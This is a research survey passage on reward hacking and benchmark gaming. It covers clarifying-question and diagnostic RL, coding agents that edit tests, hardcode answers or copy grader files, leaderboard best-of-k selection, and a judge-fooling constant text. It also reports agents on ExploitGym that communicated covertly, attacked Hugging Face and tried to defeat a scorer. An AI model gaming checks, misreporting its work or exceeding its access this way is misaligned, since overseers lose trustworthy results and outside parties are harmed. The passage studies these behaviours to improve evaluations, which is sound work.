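Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a simulated user that refuses to answer vague questions in both training and testing. Their method, CIGAsk, trains a model to ask for missing details before it answers a question, often one about a company's accounts. In one example, the user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount" without saying which year, and the table lists figures for 2018 and 2019. GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year. It is instructed to answer only the point the model asked about and to respond to vague questions by asking the model to be specific.

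A model without CIGAsk training asked the user to "provide more context". The user only restated the topic, and the model gave the wrong figure. A model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant. The user specified the year ending December 31, 2019, and the model answered correctly.

The reward has three parts. The first, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the final answer matches the right one. The second resembles the information gain in the sneaker example, but it measures how much the user's reply raises the log probability of the right answer, not of the user's whole goal. Its value for each question can range from −0.15 to 0.6. The third part depends only on whether the model asked anything at all:

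| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The third part alone would reward vague questions. If the request is ambiguous, a model gains 0.6 by asking any question instead of staying silent, even if the user only tells it to be more specific. The information gain is meant to make a good question worth more than a bad one.

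Li and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters without the information gain part of the reward. It learned to ask about as often as the version trained on all three parts, but when it asked a question, its final answers scored close to zero. It had learned to ask, but not how to get anything useful from asking. Removing information gain hurt a model with 7 billion parameters less, lowering its score after asking only from 0.77 to 0.70. The paper does not say whether the smaller model's questions were vague or failed for some other reason.

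Deng and colleagues calculated the information gain with the clarifier itself, which changes during training. Li and colleagues used a frozen copy from before the reinforcement learning, so that the clarifier could not affect its own scoring. In another experiment, they let the current clarifier do the scoring. It asked about only 23% of the ambiguous requests, compared with 87% with the frozen copy, and its overall score fell from 0.80 to 0.61. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

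The simulated user has to be reliable as well as strict. When a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, played the user, the overall score fell to 0.68. In a check of eight ambiguous requests, its answer matched its hidden intent only once, while the 7-billion-parameter version's answers matched all eight times. In one case, the model asked which expense the user meant, and the smaller user named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. Training can reward vague questions if the user reveals too much, and penalize good questions if the user answers incorrectly.

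Li and colleagues did not train a version with a cooperative user, so their results don't show how much the refusal rule contributed. But the user also pushed back during testing, so if GPT-4o followed its instructions, the model could not have earned its score by asking for "more details".

### Vague diagnoses

A model can also learn to give vague answers if the grader accepts them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to diagnose diseases from tissue samples. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists possible diagnoses and requests further tests. It then uses the results to name the most likely disease. During training, a larger language model compared the model's diagnoses with the correct one.

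Hua and colleagues found two ways of exploiting this grader. One was to add rare diseases to the list in every case, which occasionally produced a match, although some of the model's suggestions were impossible for a patient of that sex. The other was to name a category broad enough to cover many diseases, which the grader tended to accept. The rubric for the SDBench benchmark prevents the second by marking an answer wrong if it names only the general category of the disease.

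Hua and colleagues introduced a penalty for vague answers. The grader treats an answer as too vague if it also matches most of the diagnoses that the original doctors considered and rejected. Suppose the correct diagnosis is follicular lymphoma, a cancer of certain immune cells, and the doctors had ruled out two other kinds of lymphoma. The answer "lymphoma" fails because it matches both rejected diagnoses as well as the correct one. "Follicular lymphoma" passes because it matches neither rejected diagnosis. When an answer fails, it no longer counts as correct and the model loses 0.3 points. The same penalty applies to diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case.

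To discourage long lists, Hua and colleagues made the reward depend on the position of the correct diagnosis. If it is in position *i* on a list of *n* diagnoses, the model earns

$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

and it earns nothing if the correct diagnosis is missing. The setting τ, which has nothing to do with τ-bench, controls how quickly the reward falls from one position to the next. The researchers used 0.8 for the first list and 1.5 for the diagnosis after the test results.

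| Position of the correct diagnosis | Reward at τ = 0.8 | Reward at τ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Only diagnosis | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| First of two | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| First of five | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Second of five | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Last of five | 0.005 | 0.04 |

At τ = 1.5, putting four other diagnoses below the correct one halves the reward. At τ = 0.8, doing so lowers the reward by only 0.29, so the model can list alternatives more freely before it has the test results.

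The formula creates a further incentive that the researchers do not discuss. The rewards for all the positions on a list add up to 1, so the model's expected reward is a weighted average of the chances that each listed diagnosis is correct. That average can never exceed the chance that the most likely diagnosis is correct. To maximize this part of the reward alone, a model should therefore always name a single disease or, better still, a single broad category.

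The penalty has to outweigh that temptation. Suppose "lymphoma" would match the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, while the best specific guess is right 40% of the time. If the grader catches vague answers with probability *d*, "lymphoma" earns on average

$$0.9(1 - d) - 0.3d = 0.9 - 1.2d$$

The vague answer scores higher on average than the specific guess unless the grader catches at least 42% of vague answers. Only 384 of the 959 training cases (40%) came with a list of rejected diagnoses. If the grader caught every vague answer in those cases and none in the others, vague answers would still score slightly higher. The real grader may catch some vague answers without a list, and a different example would give a different threshold, but a penalty of 0.3 leaves little room for missed cases.

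Hua and colleagues compared four versions of the reward for correct diagnoses. The accuracy figures are percentages.

| Reward for a correct diagnosis | On the first list | Named first after tests | Diagnoses on the first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point anywhere on the list | 62.4 | 31.4 | 9.6 |
| By position, τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2 | 32.5 | 8.7 |
| By position, τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2 | 31.6 | 7.3 |
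| By position, τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8 | 38.2 | 7.4 |

When a correct diagnosis earned a full point anywhere on the list, extra guesses carried no penalty, and the model listed almost ten diseases. The version with two settings listed about two fewer and was more accurate both before and after the tests. Every version still listed at least seven diseases on average, far more than the single diagnosis that would maximize the reward by position.

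This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty for vagueness, and the researchers don't report how often the model gave vague diagnoses before they added the penalty. They used three other language models as graders for the final evaluation, which makes it less likely that the model had learned to satisfy one particular grader. A human expert also checked 50 cases and accepted 34% of the model's final diagnoses, while the language models accepted 38% across all cases. For a larger model without this training, the expert accepted 28% and the language models 31%. If the trained model had been using vague diagnoses to fool the graders, its gap between the expert and the language models should have been noticeably wider than the larger model's.

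## The same problem in coding tests, leaderboards and automatic graders

Researchers have measured gaming more thoroughly in coding tests than in interviews. A coding test gives an agent a software project and a task, then runs automatic checks, called unit tests, on the code it writes. The unit tests are meant to show that the code works, but agents sometimes pass them with code that doesn't.

### Passing the checks without doing the task

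Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering the unit tests of coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. For example, the description might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while one test requires it to reject 7. They told agents to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

On tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% when one expected value in the tests was wrong and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the value needed to pass it.

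Agents also cheat when an honest solution exists. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) asked seven agents to write programs that predict values from tables of data. In one task, each row comes from a source, such as a user or a device, and the same sources appear in the training data and the public test. An agent can learn how the columns relate to the value it must predict, or average the values already recorded for each source. Averaging gives a better public score but fails on a hidden test with new sources. Across three tasks, each with a different shortcut, language model judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

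Half of the runs included a rule against such shortcuts, but it lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Most of the agents seem to have known they were taking shortcuts. Six of the seven named the shortcut or questioned their own method in the large majority of their reward-hacking runs.

The runs without the rule are the closest parallel to vague questioning. Averaging past values is an ordinary technique, and it would work well if the same devices appeared again. It was a shortcut only because the designers wanted predictions for new devices, and the agents' instructions did not mention this.

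These rates depend on how tempting the designers make the shortcut, so they don't show how often agents cheat in general. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer tasks, such as searching a log for errors, and found much lower rates, from 0% to 13.9%. In one run, o3 copied the answers from one of the grader's files instead of analyzing the log.

An agent can also fit its work to the checks without breaking any rule. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents write 30 kinds of program, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system core of about 110,000. The agents could run tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as real users would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden scores was often much larger for long programs. The gap's 90th percentile,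 which only one run in ten exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. But Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent that doesn't cheat but can't get the features to work together will also have a gap. Weaker models did have larger gaps.

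### Cheating in published benchmarks

Shortcuts have also affected published results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from later versions of the software, which were still in the test environment. If it had failed all of those tasks instead, it would have scored about 61%.

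Wang and colleagues then built an agent that searches a benchmark for flaws and writes a program to exploit them. In ten popular agent benchmarks, it found 219 flaws, and it got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. This shows how misleading the scores could be, but not how often ordinary models exploit the flaws. The designers of an interview benchmark could run a similar audit by testing a model that asks only "Anything else?" and publishing its score.

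τ-bench had a simpler flaw. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) mentions an earlier audit, which found that τ-bench counted empty responses as successes. An agent that does nothing would presumably pass whenever the right outcome is to leave the database unchanged.

### Guards in coding tests

Telling agents not to cheat works unevenly. On programming puzzles with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any conflict instead of working around it. With the same instruction, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the harder SWE-bench tasks, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

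Restricting what agents can reach works better. When Zhong and colleagues hid the unit tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored that performance, though they could still write code that recognized particular tests. Thaman removed grader files and similar opportunities to cheat from the environment, which lowered the average cheating rate by 88%, from about 6.5% to 0.8%, without lowering the share of tasks the agents completed.

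Cheating also fell when agents could flag a task for a human and stop. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. This option gives agents an honest alternative when they can't finish a task. It resembles the ask_human tool in HiL-Bench, except that the agent gets no answer.

Patching individual flaws is less reliable. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark and then searched the repaired version for new exploits. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but the share of tasks open to any exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. After three rounds of repairs, that share was below 10% on all four and zero on two.

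The benchmarks that were hard to fix had deeper design problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment. SDBench has a similar weakness, since its Gatekeeper has access to everything it must withhold. Separating the agent from the grader, or the Gatekeeper from the withheld information, helps more than adding a new rule.

Researchers can also look for cheating afterward, but they disagree about the best method. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model judge was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating on programming problems and that hidden tests added little. Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. Judges may therefore be enough for short programs, while larger projects need hidden tests too.

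### Whether training teaches agents to cheat

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on imitating examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned through reinforcement learning, cheated in 13.9%. The comparison suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating but doesn't prove it, because the models' later training also differed in other ways.

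*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested coding models on 20 difficult tasks from large open-source projects, with the answers removed from the environment. Nearly every model still looked for the answers, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that leak the answers.

That explanation is plausible, but Gui did not compare models with different training. Gui also counts some searches that an honest programmer might make, such as checking what software is installed. For vague questions, Deng and colleagues saw the habit develop during training, though they published no figures.

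### Agents that investigated their scorer

The most serious known case began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

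Many of the agents had impossible tasks, much like those in *ImpossibleBench*, although ExploitGym's designers had not intended this. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer. They therefore spent much of their effort trying to make a cheat look legitimate or interfere with the scoring. The attack grew out of this work, and the agents seem to have carried it out mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers.

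The agents were trying to get around a check that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never turned on, so they could have submitted their answers and passed. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

The investigation was limited mainly to July 7 to 13, although related activity began earlier and continued afterward. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, which METR describes as often unreliable. Their conclusions about motives come mostly from the written reasoning of the agents under investigation, which may be incomplete.

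The tested model can also learn something about how the test works from a refusal rule, but this is usually harmless. When a simulated patient asks a doctor to be more specific, the easiest response is to ask a specific question, which is what the designers want. But an agent with an impossible task has no honest way to satisfy a check on its methods, so it has more reason to look for a way around the check.

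### The best of several tries

A model can also raise its score by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. The table shows how quickly this chance rises.

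| Success rate per attempt | One attempt | Best of three | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% |

Extra attempts can also hide differences between models. The models in the bottom two rows are 30 points apart after one attempt but only 11 points apart after ten.

The formula applies to a single task, and applying it to an average over many tasks can exaggerate the gain. Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. Its average is 20%, but its best-of-ten score is only about 50%, because repeated attempts don't help on the tasks it can't do.

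The same arithmetic explains why bundling many questions into one message works so well.

Reporting the best of several tries is legitimate if the user can also try several times and recognize the attempt that worked. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can discard nine failed proofs and keep the tenth. A patient who receives ten different diagnoses can't tell which one is right, even if one of them is. Evaluators should also report the number of attempts, as HiL-Bench does, and allow every model the same number.

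Feedback between attempts complicates the comparison, because the model can use it to improve its work or to find a loophole. Zhong and colleagues let agents submit up to ten solutions and told them which tests had failed. The average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench rose from 80% to 83%, while the cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

One task in *BAITBENCH* shows how repeated scoring can produce a high score by chance. The right answers are coin flips, so no method can do better than 50% on new data. In the smallest version, the public test should have 20 rows. A set of random guesses has only a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of them right, but the best of 100 independent sets has an 88% chance. An agent that kept the best set could report an accuracy of 75% or more without having learned anything.

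### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also select the best of several tries. On Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, a visitor enters a request, compares answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates each model's score from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and could then publish only the best one's score. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. Even if all the versions were equally good, some would score higher by luck, so the best score would on average be too high.

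To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because picking the best score exploits chance differences. A margin of about 20 points means a score typically varies by about 10 points. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average, at least until more votes arrived.

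The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink toward zero as visitors cast new votes.

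Singh and colleagues also argued that only a few favored developers knew they could test many versions. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that it let any developer submit as many versions as its system could handle. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address developers' ability to publish only their best score.

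The current policy, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several private versions. If a developer releases one of them, that version's score stays preliminary until it gets enough new votes. A developer that offers a model on the site before general release must also confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

New votes remove the luck from the winner's score, but the developer still benefits from choosing the version that the site's visitors like best. LMArena considers this an advantage, because it helps developers find their best models. Singh and colleagues worry that choosing this way produces models that do well on the leaderboard and on little else. When they increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with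 limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and uses a language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to a leaderboard based on human votes.

### Answers written for an automatic grader

Human votes take weeks to collect, so researchers also built tests with a language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular one in 2024, has 805 requests. For each, a version of GPT-4 compares the tested model's answer with a reference answer and picks the better one. Such judges tend to pick longer answers, so a model could win more often just by writing more. AlpacaEval therefore also reports a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length.

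Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, showed that this correction left a much larger loophole. They submitted a "model" that gave the same text in reply to every request. Texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the comparisons. But a text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions made the judge mix up the answers, and it had a length-controlled win rate of 76.8%. Automatic tuning raised this to 86.5%. The best verified score for a real model at the time was 57.5%.

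Without the length correction, the tuned text won 76.9% of the time. The correction is meant to stop answers from scoring higher just for being long, but it added almost ten points to the tuned text's win rate because the text was short.

A model can give this text, like the question "Anything else?", in every case without reading the case. Human judges would have rejected the text every time, but a doctor might reasonably ask the question.

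Researchers now rely less on language model judges when a program can check the result. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark of long professional tasks that uses such judges for under 7% of its workflows. Wang and colleagues still list misleading the judge as one of eight common flaws in agent benchmarks, but rate it as one of the less severe.

Checking results with a program does not show how the agent got them. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* also cites Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who found that agents broke the required procedure in 27% to 78% of the successes that benchmarks reported. In customer service, for example, an agent might issue the right refund without first checking who the customer was.

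When a benchmark still needs a language model judge, its designers can test the judge as well. Prasad and colleagues had a third model, from a different family than any of the agents, regrade all 1,258 runs of *BAITBENCH*. It classified 59.5% of the runs as reward hacking, close to the 57.1% in the original grading. Interview benchmarks will probably keep using such judges, because a correct free-text diagnosis can be worded in many ways. These benchmarks therefore need a rule against vague diagnoses as well as one against vague questions.

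### How vague questioning compares

| Kind of gaming | Where the loophole lies | Against instructions? | Does training strengthen it? | What works against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking vague questions | Information source | Only if the test forbids them | Yes, but without published figures | Software that keeps facts from vague questions |
| Passing checks without doing the task | Environment | Often | Probably | Hidden tests and restricted access |
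| Publishing the best of several tries | Reporting | No, the developer decides | Not necessary | Publishing every try or testing the winner again |
| Shaping answers for a grader | Grader | Not always | Yes, if the grader's rating is the reward | Checking results with a program and testing the judge |

The guards in the last column change what earns a high score, and none of them depends on the model's cooperation. Instructions have worked less well, both for the agents in *BAITBENCH* and for Du and colleagues' simulated patient. In an interview, the tested model may ignore a ban on vague questions, and the information source may answer them even if told not to.

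Each safeguard also closes only one loophole. A refusal rule does not stop a developer from running the same benchmark ten times and publishing the best result. Hiding the unit tests from a coding agent does not help if a simulated colleague tells the agent everything the tests check.

A model that asks a simulated patient "Is there anything else?" breaks no rule unless the test forbids the question, whereas a coding agent that edits unit tests after being told to leave them alone is cheating because it disobeys an instruction. The designers of the patient test are at fault for letting the answer reveal too much.

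The two kinds of gaming also let a model skip different amounts of the work. The answers that IQuest-Coder-V1 copied are no evidence of whether it can fix software, but a doctor model that gets the whole case with one broad question still has to make the diagnosis.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) offers a way to describe such cases without calling them cheating. It separates three questions: whether a benchmark has a loophole, whether the agent used it, and whether the score is misleading as a result. If an agent changes a file it should have left alone, the score counts as misleading only if it would drop sharply once the evaluators undid the change.

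Designers could apply the same test to an interview by deleting every fact that the model obtained with a vague question and asking it to diagnose the patient again from the remaining conversation. If the diagnosis is still right, the vague questions did not inflate the model's accuracy. If it is wrong, the model depended on what the patient volunteered, which may be acceptable in a clinic but not in a test of how well the model asks questions.
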